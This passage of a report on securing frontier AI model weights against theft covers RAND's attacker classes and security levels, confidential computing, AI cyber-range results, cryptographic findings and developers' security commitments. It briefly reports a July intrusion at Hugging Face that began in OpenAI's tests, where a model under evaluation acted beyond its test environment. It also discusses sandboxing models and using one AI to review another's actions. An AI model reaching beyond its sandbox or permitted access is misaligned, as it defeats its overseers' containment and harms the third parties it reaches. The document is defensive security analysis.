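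An attack succeeds if it brings the intruder closer to the weights, even if most of the work remains. Gaining control of a random employee's device with no useful permissions does not count. A score of 5 therefore does not mean an 80% chance of losing the model. If a theft needed three steps in a row and each had a 60% chance, the whole theft would succeed about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). An attacker with several alternatives at each step would have a better chance. To estimate the chance of theft, a team has to know which steps are necessary and which are alternatives, and it can record this in an attack tree.

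Each score also combines three conditions: the weakness exists at the target, the attacker can exploit it, and the attacker is willing to, given the cost and risk. A low score can therefore reflect caution rather than inability. For example, a military takeover scores only 2 for OC5, presumably because the consequences would deter a leading state, even though its army could easily enter an office. Willingness can change faster than ability. If a government came to see a model as decisive for its security, some of these scores would rise without any new technique.

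### A worked example

One vector in the "bypassing" category is "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data". It covers forgotten backups and leftover checkpoints, which access registers often miss.

| Class | Score | Chance that one operation succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 2 | 20–40% |
| OC2 | 2 | 20–40% |
| OC3 | 3 | 40–60% |
| OC4 | 5 | More than 80% |
| OC5 | 5 | More than 80% |

On these figures, a lone professional with several weeks falls in the same band as an amateur with several days. A criminal group or an insider has a roughly even chance of success, and a state will usually succeed. A developer can reduce the chance of success for all five classes by finding and deleting its stray copies, and few other precautions do this as cheaply.

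These are the chances for one operation, and a well-known company will face many. If each of n operations succeeds with probability p, and the operations are independent of one another, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If five independent operations at OC1 or OC2 each have a 20% chance of success, the bottom of the band, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%. At 40%, the top of the band, it is 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%. The company would probably suffer at least one successful operation even though most would fail.

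Independence is an assumption, and for a single company it is a doubtful one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company has a stray copy, and that an operation finds and uses an existing copy 60% of the time. One operation then has a 30% chance of success, in the middle of the band. The formula gives 83% for five such operations, but the copy is either there for all five or for none of them, so the true figure is:

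0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵) ≈ 49%

If all five operations succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 20–40%. The formula better suits five operations against five different companies. For one developer, 67–92% is closer to an upper estimate, though attackers who learn from each other's failures could raise the real figure.

Repetition also matters for vectors with the lowest score, since a score of 1 covers any chance of success up to 20%. If 20 independent operations each have a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. A threat model therefore needs a rough estimate of the number of attempts for each class.

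### Where the experts disagreed

RAND's experts mostly agreed about ordinary digital attacks, which make up the first four categories in the table. Their views varied widely on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and access to isolated or closed systems. Opinions were especially mixed on side-channel attacks, which use information that leaks from a machine's physical behaviour, and on ready access to large numbers of zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about.

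They also agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, probably because criminals' methods become public when their victims investigate, while states keep theirs secret. An expert's background therefore seems to matter. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts about protecting know-how, some with a traditional cybersecurity background doubted that advanced physical protection was necessary or worth its cost. Those from the intelligence community mostly considered it essential against states. They may have known of cases that the others had not seen, or their former work may have made such cases seem more common than they are.

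Most experts agreed that nobody could be very certain about the AI-specific vectors. They also generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

The published table gives a single number for each entry, so a 3 that everyone supported looks the same as a 3 halfway between people who said 1 and people who said 5. For the disputed categories at OC4 and OC5, a developer would be wise to check whether its decisions would change if the score were one point higher. If so, it can consult someone who has worked on state operations.

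### Why the scores may be too low

RAND warns that its scores may underestimate the threat. Only some attacks become public, and advanced operations are especially likely to stay hidden, since most last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of its national security experts said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. States have also developed new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them, so the list of 38 vectors is probably incomplete.

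The scores for states are mostly based on a foreign government that wants to steal the weights secretly. Protecting the weights is much harder for a developer whose own country's intelligence services are known to use state powers against domestic organisations, because those services can act openly and in their own country.

Organisations that spend heavily on security can still be breached. RAND lists severe breaches at American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested far more in security than the average company in the scoring exercise.

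The scores may also be too high for a particular developer, mainly because they are based on a weakly protected victim and the most capable attacker in each class. But the developer can adjust for these using information it has, such as its own precautions and the attackers it expects.

 The developer can't make a similar correction for attacks that nobody has disclosed.

### What has aged since 2024

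RAND marked seven vectors as likely to change very quickly, including all five AI-specific ones. It scored one of these, distillation, no higher than 2 for criminals and 3 for OC5. If the American agencies' account of the 2026 distillation campaigns is right, those scores were too low.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions of all five classes word for word in July 2026, though their expert workshop took place in May 2025. Their scores are hard to compare with the earlier ones because the experts gave yes-or-no answers about feasibility, which the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale. A 4 may therefore reflect how many experts said yes rather than a 60–80% chance of success.

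The abilities of AI models have changed far more. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended company network simulated by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). By November two OpenAI models could do the same to a much stronger one, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

Zero Energy is AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weakness for models to find, but AISI planted none in this one.

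| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had expected this range "to hold for a lot longer."

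The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and the network had no active defenders. Security staff at a real company would have had a median of 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra and shut it out, but only if something had alerted them.

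Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results from another set of tests, on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" group. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's 2024 study. Together, the two sets of tests support the conclusion that these models have recently improved a lot, but not that they can break into every system.

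### Budget and headcount after cheap AI

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run fits OC1 in people, time and money. One person could start it, it finished within a day, and it cost about a sixth of an amateur's $1,000 budget. However, its success against a hardened network is above the OC1 level.

This is less of a problem for the definitions than for the labels. Each class covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" those of a certain team, so the team is a benchmark for capability. An amateur whose AI agents match ten experienced professionals is running an OC3 operation, whatever it costs. But a developer can no longer infer the class from the attacker's size or funds, and "hobbyist" no longer reliably describes OC1.

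OpenAI measures the capabilities of models instead of the resources of attackers. A model reaches its "Critical" cybersecurity threshold if, for example, it can devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. This definition does not depend on staff or spending, so it does not go out of date when attacks become cheaper. However, it leaves out motive, existing access and physical reach, all of which a threat model needs. A developer can test models to see how much ability money now buys, and use RAND's classes to describe who might use that ability.

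For now, amateur attackers are limited mainly by their lack of access to a capable model without safeguards. Some of the developer's staff and outside evaluators have that access, and anyone who stole the weights would have it too. Access to such a model should therefore raise an attacker's rating. For example, a contractor with modest skills and a forgotten login to an unrestricted test version may be more dangerous than their job title suggests.

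Models that anyone can download could remove this limit. In 2025 they trailed the frontier in cyber ability by six to ten months, and AISI has since measured a narrower gap. Even with a ten-month lag, downloadable models would have GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities by about September 2027. AISI cautions that its finding cannot be used to predict whether these models will match the most recent jumps.

Attackers can also make more attempts when each one is cheaper. At the median cost, $1,000 pays for five runs and OC2's $10,000 pays for 59. Runs of the same model probably miss the same things, so 59 runs are less independent than attempts by 59 different people. A developer should still raise the number of attempts it expects from the lower attacker classes.

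AI helps attackers most in five of the nine categories, the four digital ones and the AI-specific one, where software can do much of the work. These five contain 20 of the 38 vectors. A lone attacker with excellent AI agents still can't walk into a data centre, and would find it hard to place a candidate in a job there. Such an attacker might rate OC3 for digital attacks and OC1 for physical ones, which a single rating can't show. Giving each attacker one rating for digital attacks and another for attacks that need people to be physically present would fix this while keeping RAND's classes.

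Each rating also needs a date and the evidence behind it. Only about seven months separated the first success on AISI's weakly defended network from the tests on Zero Energy, so a developer that reviewed its ratings once a year could have missed the entire change.

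## Checking assumptions carried over from application security

Many of the engineers who protect AI models learned their work in application security, which covers websites, databases and business software. They bring its assumptions to AI, often without stating them. *AI Security Priorities* warns that current AI systems often rely on approaches borrowed from traditional software, which may not be enough to protect weights. A developer can list these assumptions in its threat model and test each one.

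| Assumption | Result for a frontier developer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Patches and new keys repair a breach | Fails for weights, survives for credentials | Nobody can recall a copied model |
| Encryption in storage and in transit is enough | Fails | A machine has to decrypt the weights to use them |
| The developer can trust its host | Weakens | The host's staff control the machines that hold decrypted weights |
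| Standard encryption will last | Weakens | AI models have found flaws in some of it |
| Authorised use is harmless use | Weakens | Many permitted requests can add up to a serious loss |
| Test systems matter less than live ones | Fails | Tests use real models, often with fewer safeguards |
| Software under test is passive | Fails | A model can act on whatever it can reach |
| The cost of an attack deters it | Fails for states, weakens for others | States reuse tools they have already paid for |
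| Known incidents show the true rate | Fails | A copied file stays in place, and victims may keep quiet |

### Repairing a breach

When intruders steal passwords from an online shop, the shop fixes the flaw and makes everyone choose a new password, so the stolen ones no longer work there. Some stolen data, such as medical histories, can't be replaced this way, but application security still puts much of its effort into fast recovery.

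Recovery of this kind doesn't work for weights. New keys may prevent a second theft, but the thief's copy runs without them. *AI Security Priorities* describes model theft as largely outside existing incident response plans, with no clear way to detect, trace or remedy it. The paper suggests that AI providers prepare to cut off API access, freeze fine-tuning or return to a known safe checkpoint. Those steps help when somebody has altered or misused a model, but they don't retrieve a stolen copy.

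A stolen model loses value over time because the thief has one fixed version while the developer keeps improving its own. In 2025, freely downloadable models were only six to ten months behind the frontier in cyber ability, so after about that long the thief would have little that other people couldn't download legally. This limits the commercial loss, but someone could do a lot of harm in ten months, particularly if the developer took half that time to notice the theft.

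The developer therefore needs a different recovery plan for weights. If it notices the theft early, it can interrupt the copying, because terabytes take time to move. If the thief already has a complete copy, most of what the developer can usefully do is report the theft to the authorities and warn the people whom the model's abilities threaten, so that they can strengthen their defences. For stolen credentials, infected test machines and altered checkpoints, the usual repairs work as well as they do elsewhere.

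### Encryption in storage and in transit

A stolen backup is useless without the key, so many companies encrypt data in storage and in transit and assume that is enough. RAND also calls for encryption at its lower security levels. Level 1 requires keys of at least 128 bits, and level 2 requires 256-bit keys for stored data, with the keys held in a separate management system.

Encrypted data is harder to protect when a machine is using it. A shop's software can decrypt one customer's record, show it and discard it. But a machine serving a model has to keep all the weights in memory, in readable form, for as long as the service runs, so someone who controls that machine can read them without breaking the encryption.

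Encryption in storage and in transit is still necessary for backups and transfers, but it does not protect model weights while they are loaded in memory for use, which is most of their working life. Ordinary applications have a similar weakness, since an intruder who controls a shop's server can request record after record. It is worse for weights because the readable copy is complete and permanent, and a large service has many such copies.

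### Trust in the host

When a company rents computers, the host usually secures the buildings and machines, and the company secures its own software. This is sensible for a small developer, and RAND advises relying on established providers at the lower security levels. A large host also has a strong reason not to read its customers' data, since customers would leave if they found out.

That reason applies to the host as a company, but it is less reassuring about a technician acting alone, an intruder in the host's own systems, or a government that can give the host orders. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* says that owners of models cannot trust that the host's operating system or its most powerful administrators will not inspect or steal the weights. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, sells a remedy, but the description is accurate for any machine without such protection.

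American cloud companies plan to run data centres in partner countries, where local employees or governments may be an additional threat. elsiejang1's blog post *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* points out that a model's security then depends on the least secure chip and data centre that hold it. Weights that a developer has spent years protecting at home could therefore still be stolen from a site abroad.

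A developer that only wants to keep out ordinary criminals can still assume that its host is trustworthy, but one that wants to keep out states has to treat the host as a possible route of attack or find a way to use the host's machines without trusting the people who run them.

### Confidential computing

In confidential computing, the processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts its memory. This is meant to stop programs outside the area, including the operating system and the administrator's tools, from reading what is inside.

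The developer also needs proof that a distant machine really works this way before sending it anything. The check is called attestation, and NVIDIA describes it for its own chips:

1. The machine starts, and its processors produce a signed report on their hardware and software.
2. A verification service compares the report with a list of known good values.
3. If they match, the developer releases the key that decrypts the model.
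4. The machine decrypts the weights inside the protected area and starts to answer requests.

RAND adds that the key should be generated inside the protected area and never leave it. This is stricter than sending a key in from outside, because no employee ever holds the key. RAND also says the area should run only signed, audited code that can't output anything except the model's answers. Without that output restriction, a machine could pass every check and still run an approved program that outputs the weights.

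Hardware for confidential computing has improved quickly. NVIDIA's first GPU to support it, the H100, shipped in 2023. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support on that generation and the next two, Blackwell and Rubin. A large model runs on many processors at once, so the links between them also need protection. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, is the first system to protect a whole rack, including its 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and all the connections between them.

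Adoption has been slower. *AI Security Priorities* describes a substantial gap between demonstrations and working services, although Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to close it. Companies still have trouble managing keys for thousands of machines, and chipmakers have no common format for attestation. Security staff also lose sight of what happens inside the protected area, which makes incidents there harder to investigate. Most of the work so far covers answering requests, with less on training, where the same weights are just as exposed.

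Physical access is the most serious limit of confidential computing. In 2024 RAND noted that confidential computing on graphics processors did not protect against physical attacks, and made such protection a condition for its fourth security level. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses from Nvidia, AMD, and Intel* (Goodin, 2025) reported that physical attacks had since weakened the secure enclaves of all three manufacturers. The technology is therefore most useful against a host's remote administrators and least useful against people who can open the machine, including other employees of the host.

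An attestation result can also be out of date. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists new flaws in these systems every year from 2022 to 2024, and records that some vulnerable machines still passed as trusted months after researchers disclosed the problem. NVIDIA says its check typically runs once, at startup, so a machine that passed in March could still be running in June with a flaw disclosed in April. The developer can repeat the check on a schedule and withdraw keys from machines that miss an update.

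Confidential computing also moves the developer's trust from the host to the chip maker, whose keys sign the attestation reports. For most developers this is a good exchange, since it is easier to examine a few chip designs than to vet every technician in every data centre.

### Hardware that never releases the weights

A more ambitious proposal is a device that lets people use the weights but has no function for reading them. Banks and certificate authorities already protect their most important cryptographic keys this way, in hardware security modules. The module signs or decrypts what its owner sends, and the key stays inside. In 2024, RAND recommended developing a similar device for AI and knew of no existing one.

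*AI Security Priorities* calls the device a secure weight module. Ordinary confidential computing depends on dozens of components, any of which could expose the weights if it failed. The module would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions. It would store the weights in a part of memory that the developer could write to only once, and keep questions, calculations and answers in a separate part. The only paths between the two parts would be those the calculation needs. A tamper-resistant case would surround everything, and a separate monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything unusual.

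Such a simple design might also allow engineers to prove mathematically that it works as intended, which is impractical for a normal graphics processor with billions of transistors. But existing modules hold small chips that perform a few cryptographic operations, and this one needs the power of a full AI processor inside a sealed case. The paper suggests a target of less than 10% lost performance. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance that works against states will take 18 months to four years to develop, and the complete module is probably several years from production.

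A manufacturer might go further and build the weights into the chip itself. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, considers this possible in theory but unlikely to suit the industry. Each chip could run only one model, and developers replace their models too often for that.

Even a perfect secure weight module would output answers that people could use to train other models. *AI Security Priorities* treats this as an open problem. Cryptographers spent decades establishing which operations a security module can safely offer, and nobody has done the equivalent work for AI models. A developer planning for 2027 should rely on confidential computing, allowing for its known gaps, and not on a secure weight module.

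### Whether standard encryption will last

All these protections depend on encryption and digital signatures. The usual advice in application security is to treat the standard methods as settled, choose a well-known one, use it correctly and focus on other risks. This has been good advice because mistakes in using cryptography have been far more common than failures of the mathematics.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had separately discovered mathematical flaws in some widely used internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies are withholding their methods and did not name the affected algorithms. They had expected to take several years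 to move their own systems to the new standards, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier.

Three days earlier, the US government had urged organisations to make the same move. Eight technology companies supported the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed on the findings. He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two widely used older methods, could be at risk (Ma, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, 2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’* (2026) interprets the later statement as a strong sign that no general collapse is imminent. Both views are consistent with replacing the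 older methods quickly but in an orderly way.

A frontier developer's stored weights are usually protected by symmetric encryption, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts the file. RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography let two machines that have never communicated agree on a key, and they underlie many digital signatures. If those two methods failed, the weak points would be transfers between sites, logins, the signatures on approved models, and attestation.

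Someone who recorded an encrypted transfer this year might be able to read it in a few years, but the model would be old by then. A forged signature would be dangerous immediately, because a server could accept an altered model as genuine. Attestation may take longest to fix, since some of its keys are built into chips. A developer that has to prioritize could start with the signatures on releases and with transfers of unreleased models.

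New cryptographic methods can also fail. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes how researchers using Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a signature method designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. They also found a new way to attack a reduced version of AES, the most common symmetric encryption method. Neither result affects systems in use.

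The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), gave the best argument for calm. He said there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is already replacing its old cryptographic methods and AI can expose weak candidates before everyone depends on them. His argument does not cover the case in which AI solves all the hard problems that cryptography relies on. The December findings fit his argument so far, since they concern older methods and not the new standards.

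The assumption is therefore weaker, but it still holds. Two companies found these flaws independently, so a developer shouldn't expect them to stay secret. Its threat model should record which method protects each asset, who can replace that method and how long that would take.

### Authorised use

In most business software, a user's permissions alone decide whether a request is allowed. An accountant with permission to read invoices can read them without giving a reason. With a model, requests that are harmless one at a time can be harmful in total, as distillation shows. RAND warns that researchers' tools carry the same risk. It isn't enough to check that a tool doesn't copy the weights, because a tool that reveals a tiny amount each time may reveal everything to someone who uses it often enough.

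Security teams already know how to deal with misuse by users who logged in correctly, because banks have long watched for fraud by such customers. They have to judge patterns as well as single requests. RAND's third security level includes monitoring that adds up unusual behaviour across all of a user's sessions, and across all users at a given time, to catch someone who divides the work among many accounts.

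The assumption is even less reliable for AI agents. Permission systems are designed for people with stable jobs and fairly predictable habits, whereas an agent may exist for ten minutes and use five different systems. An agent that inherits all the permissions of the employee who started it can do far more than its task requires. *AI Security Priorities* recommends giving each agent a temporary identity with permissions for that task only. This also makes the logs more useful, because they connect each action to a task.

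Asking people to approve every sensitive action doesn't scale well. An engineer who received 200 requests a day and spent two minutes on each would need nearly seven hours, and would probably start approving them unread. Having a second agent approve them is quick but gives less protection than it appears to. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of harmful changes will both miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they are models that learned from similar data and have exactly the same blind spots. Human review is better reserved for the few actions that would be hard or impossible to reverse, with fixed technical limits on the rest.

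### Test systems and the software in them

Companies often protect test systems lightly because the customers and orders in them are invented. In AI development, a test environment may also be invented, but it contains the real model, and testers may have switched off some of the model's safeguards. RAND's fifth security level reverses the usual priority by calling for training, and research that needs direct access to the weights, to take place on a completely isolated network, from which no more than 50 gigabytes may leave each month. Live services get special hardware instead, because customers have to reach them.

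The label "test" is a poor guide to how much protection a system needs. Live systems have more copies and more contact with strangers, and many tests need little protection. RAND, for example, leaves research on small models out of its research environment. To decide how much protection a test needs, a developer can check which model the machine holds, which safeguards are off and what the machine can connect to.

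Testers of ordinary software also assume that a program will do only what its code specifies, and that if it fails, it will crash or give a wrong answer. The July intrusion at Hugging Face, which began in OpenAI's tests, showed that this assumption does not hold for capable models. OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

People who study malicious software have always expected it to try to spread, so they run it in isolation. Evaluators of AI models can borrow many of their practices. But a virus usually follows a fixed program, while a model can try something different on every run, so a sandbox's past success is weaker evidence that it will contain a model than that it will contain a virus. Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked threat modelling of AI systems that attack their own infrastructure fifth in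 cost-effectiveness.

### The cost of an attack

Security teams often aim to make an attack cost more than it would earn. They estimate the price of each step, and RAND gives the example of a flaw in the Chrome browser that might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. For an attacker who uses a tool n times, however, the cost of one operation is:

c = F/n + m

F is the cost of developing the tool and m is the additional cost of each use. If F is $500,000 and m is $5,000, a tool used in only one operation costs $505,000. If it is used in 50 operations, the average cost is $15,000 per operation. States routinely reuse their tools, so their cost per operation is closer to $15,000.

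Reusing a tool does carry a risk, because every operation might expose it and the state would then lose it for all its other targets. States therefore have a reason to save their best tools for the most valuable targets. This makes an ordinary company less likely to face those tools, but it doesn't protect a developer of frontier models, which is one of the most valuable targets.

Attacks are also getting cheaper for everyone else. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) covers an August open letter in which more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, because AI makes sophisticated abilities cheaper and more accessible. Some of the signatories sell security products. The signatories also argue that AI gives defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, so defence may become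 cheaper too.

Making an attack more expensive still deters criminals who want a profit, because they can choose an easier victim. When the attacker is a state, the developer learns more by asking whether an operation would succeed and whether anybody would notice.

### Counting known incidents

Application security has plenty of data. RAND cites almost 30,000 critical software flaws reported in a decade, and a public database listing at least 186 flaws that were discovered in 2022 and used in real attacks. A company can use figures like these to decide what to fix first.

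Nothing similar exists for stolen weights, and the lack of confirmed thefts from frontier developers is hard to interpret. Suppose the public learns of one theft in five. If k thefts had taken place, the chance that nobody outside had heard of any would be:

0.8ᵏ

For three thefts, this is about 51%. The one-in-five figure is only an illustration, but it shows that several thefts could have occurred even if none is publicly known.

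Some thefts would become known, because a thief who wants attention posts the files, as happened with LLaMA, and a criminal has to find buyers. The record of known thefts is therefore reasonable evidence that such thieves have rarely succeeded against frontier developers. It is weak evidence about states, which would use a stolen model quietly.

A developer can collect some evidence of its own. RAND suggests honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has a reason to visit. If anyone opens the file, the security team gets an alert. Many experts doubt that honeypots work, and a lack of alerts is only weak evidence that no one has broken in, since a careful intruder may avoid the honeypot. But an alert is much stronger evidence than any industry average.

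### What makes the defender's work easier

Some differences between weights and business data help the defender. Bank staff have to read customers' records to do their jobs, whereas most work with a model can go through an interface that makes the weights hard to copy. At RAND's fourth security level, this interface runs on simple, specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary programs, so an intruder would find little to take over.

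Small leaks of model weights are also less harmful than small leaks of customer data. If 1% of a bank's ten million customer records leak, 100,000 customers are affected. RAND thinks it is unclear whether 1% of a model's weights would be useful to anyone, but cautions that this may change and that a quarter of some models' weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities.

The size of the file helps most, because the developer can limit outgoing traffic. The time needed to move a useful copy through such a limit is:

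T = S / (k × r)

The time needed to steal a model's weights is the size of the smallest useful copy divided by the amount of data allowed out each year. If a two-terabyte model has a limit of 1% a year, or 20 gigabytes, copying the full file would take 100 years. RAND advises developers to assume that a useful copy could be at least 10 times smaller than the file, which reduces this to at most ten years. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that weights can be compressed much further than is usual, which weakens the argument that the file's size protects it. Developers should leave a wide margin and recalculate their limits as this research advances.

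RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Which view is right probably depends on the environment. One of RAND's examples allows a research server to send out 400 kilobytes an hour. RAND estimates that a person can't read more than about 100 bits a second, or 360 kilobytes in an eight-hour day. A researcher who reads results on a screen would hardly notice the limit, but one who needs to export large sets of measurements would.

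A public service is harder to limit. For its fourth level, RAND suggests capping everything that leaves the protected machines at perhaps 5% of the weights' size per year. For a two-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 3.2 kilobytes a second. At four bytes per token, the machines could together send roughly 800 tokens a second. That might be enough for one small installation, but a popular service would need many installations with separate caps, or a much higher cap. A higher cap is still of some use if the developer also checks what is leaving, because answers to customers are mostly readable text in predictable amounts.

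### Practices that carry over unchanged

Most everyday security work needs no adaptation. RAND's experts largely agreed on its first two levels, which consist mainly of practices that would suit a bank or a shop:

- Install security updates quickly. The second level allows seven days for staff devices and 21 for live systems.
- Give each person their own account, with a hardware key for sensitive access and only the permissions the job requires.
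- Keep logs that nobody can edit afterwards.
- Encrypt every disk and all network traffic.
- Train staff to recognise fraudulent messages, and let them report a lost laptop without blame.
- Check suppliers' security before signing a contract.
- Pay outsiders to look for flaws, and fix what they find.

A company with far more advanced defences can still be breached if it neglects these basics. Attackers breached LastPass, which stores its customers' passwords, through a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had released a fix more than two years earlier.

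RAND also advises organisations at these levels to buy established security products rather than write their own, since home-made systems are more likely to introduce new flaws than to remove old ones. Frontier developers may be tempted to ignore this because they employ many good programmers. Custom work makes sense later, for the parts no product covers, such as the interface to the weights.

Software should enforce the rules wherever possible. People have sent millions of emails meant for the American military to addresses in Mali by typing .ml instead of .mil. Reminding people to type carefully probably won't prevent this mistake, but a mail system can block it.

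## Setting a level of protection and checking that it is met

A threat model is only useful once a developer turns it into requirements that staff can carry out and outsiders can test. The developer decides which attackers it intends to stop, chooses measures to match, and collects evidence that the measures work. In December 2026, the available evidence suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic could stop most criminals but not a determined state.

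### From threats to requirements

Suppose a threat model includes the risk that a criminal group could reach the weights through a forgotten backup. The developer could require that, from March, no backup outside the central store contain an unreleased model. The head of infrastructure would be responsible for this, and an outside team would search for stray copies every three months. If the team found one, the developer would have failed the requirement. This is better than an instruction to "protect the backups", because nobody could tell whether staff had followed that instruction.

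Different models can have different target levels of protection. An old model that customers already use may need less protection than an unreleased one without safety training. A model's least protected copy determines its level, so a model kept at level 4 in the developer's building and at level 2 with a partner has level 2 protection.

The team should also write down which attackers it has decided not to stop. Otherwise customers and regulators may assume that the protection works against every attacker, and nobody will know to revisit the decision when the model becomes more valuable.

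### RAND's five security levels

Each of RAND's security levels corresponds to the class of attacker with the same number, from amateurs (OC1) to a leading state's top-priority operations (OC5).

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | An established cloud provider as the main store; encryption keys of at least 128 bits |
| SL2 | Lone professionals looking for an opportunity | A record of who has access to what; fast security updates; a response team available at all hours |
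| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A few central stores for all copies; no permanent access; outside testers who start with an employee's credentials |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | Confidential computing that also resists physical attack; access to the weights only through simple, specialised hardware; a cap on total output |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for training and sensitive research; a limit of 50 gigabytes a month leaving it |

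Insider threats first come into scope at SL3, so a developer at SL2 may have little to stop one of its own engineers from copying the weights. A company that advertises security "in line with RAND" without giving a level has therefore not told its customers whether its security covers insiders.

Even SL5, the highest level, does not guarantee protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn that level into detailed requirements for data centres, says that a developer who reaches it "could plausibly thwart" top-priority state operations. RAND offers its levels as benchmarks rather than as a standard, and it does not certify companies. Two competent reviewers could disagree about whether a company with most of the SL3 measures has reached SL3.

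### What developers promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own plan is to maintain or improve its present safeguards and security controls, which it calls "ASL-3" protections.

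SL4 appears only in Anthropic's recommendations for the industry. Anthropic recommends roughly that level for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI. For the latter, it also recommends protection against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

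A different document, Anthropic's August risk report, sets out which attackers ASL-3 covers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal security blog, summarises the relevant appendix. In its summary, ASL-3 covers cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use new combinations of zero-day flaws.

Anthropic had narrowed this scope in May 2025, shortly before it first applied ASL-3 to a model. Until then, the only insiders it had explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the biological threat it had in mind required many people to use an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than a theft. It added that relatively few employees might be capable of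 stealing the weights. That makes a theft less likely but doesn't limit the damage, because one thief could give many people an unguarded model by posting the weights online, as happened with LLaMA.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires stronger security for models that reach its "High" capability threshold. It describes types of control, such as layered defences and restricted access, but does not use RAND's security levels. Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends RAND's SL2 for models that could give significant help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it.

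| Developer | Attackers in scope | Attackers out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Cybercriminals, hacktivists, corporate spies | Sophisticated insiders; states using new combinations of zero-day flaws |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No target class of attacker | No explicit exclusions |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Those of the RAND level recommended for each capability | By implication, insiders at SL2 and states at SL2 and SL3 |

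Read literally, Google DeepMind's framework allows a model that could help with biological weapons to have no special protection against the company's own staff. The company's actual protection may be much better, since a large company has many other reasons to guard against insiders. OpenAI's framework is the hardest to judge, because a reader can't tell whether the company means to stop a foreign intelligence service. These documents change often. Anthropic alone put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026, so any comparison needs to give the date of each version.

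### The dispute over cloud hosts

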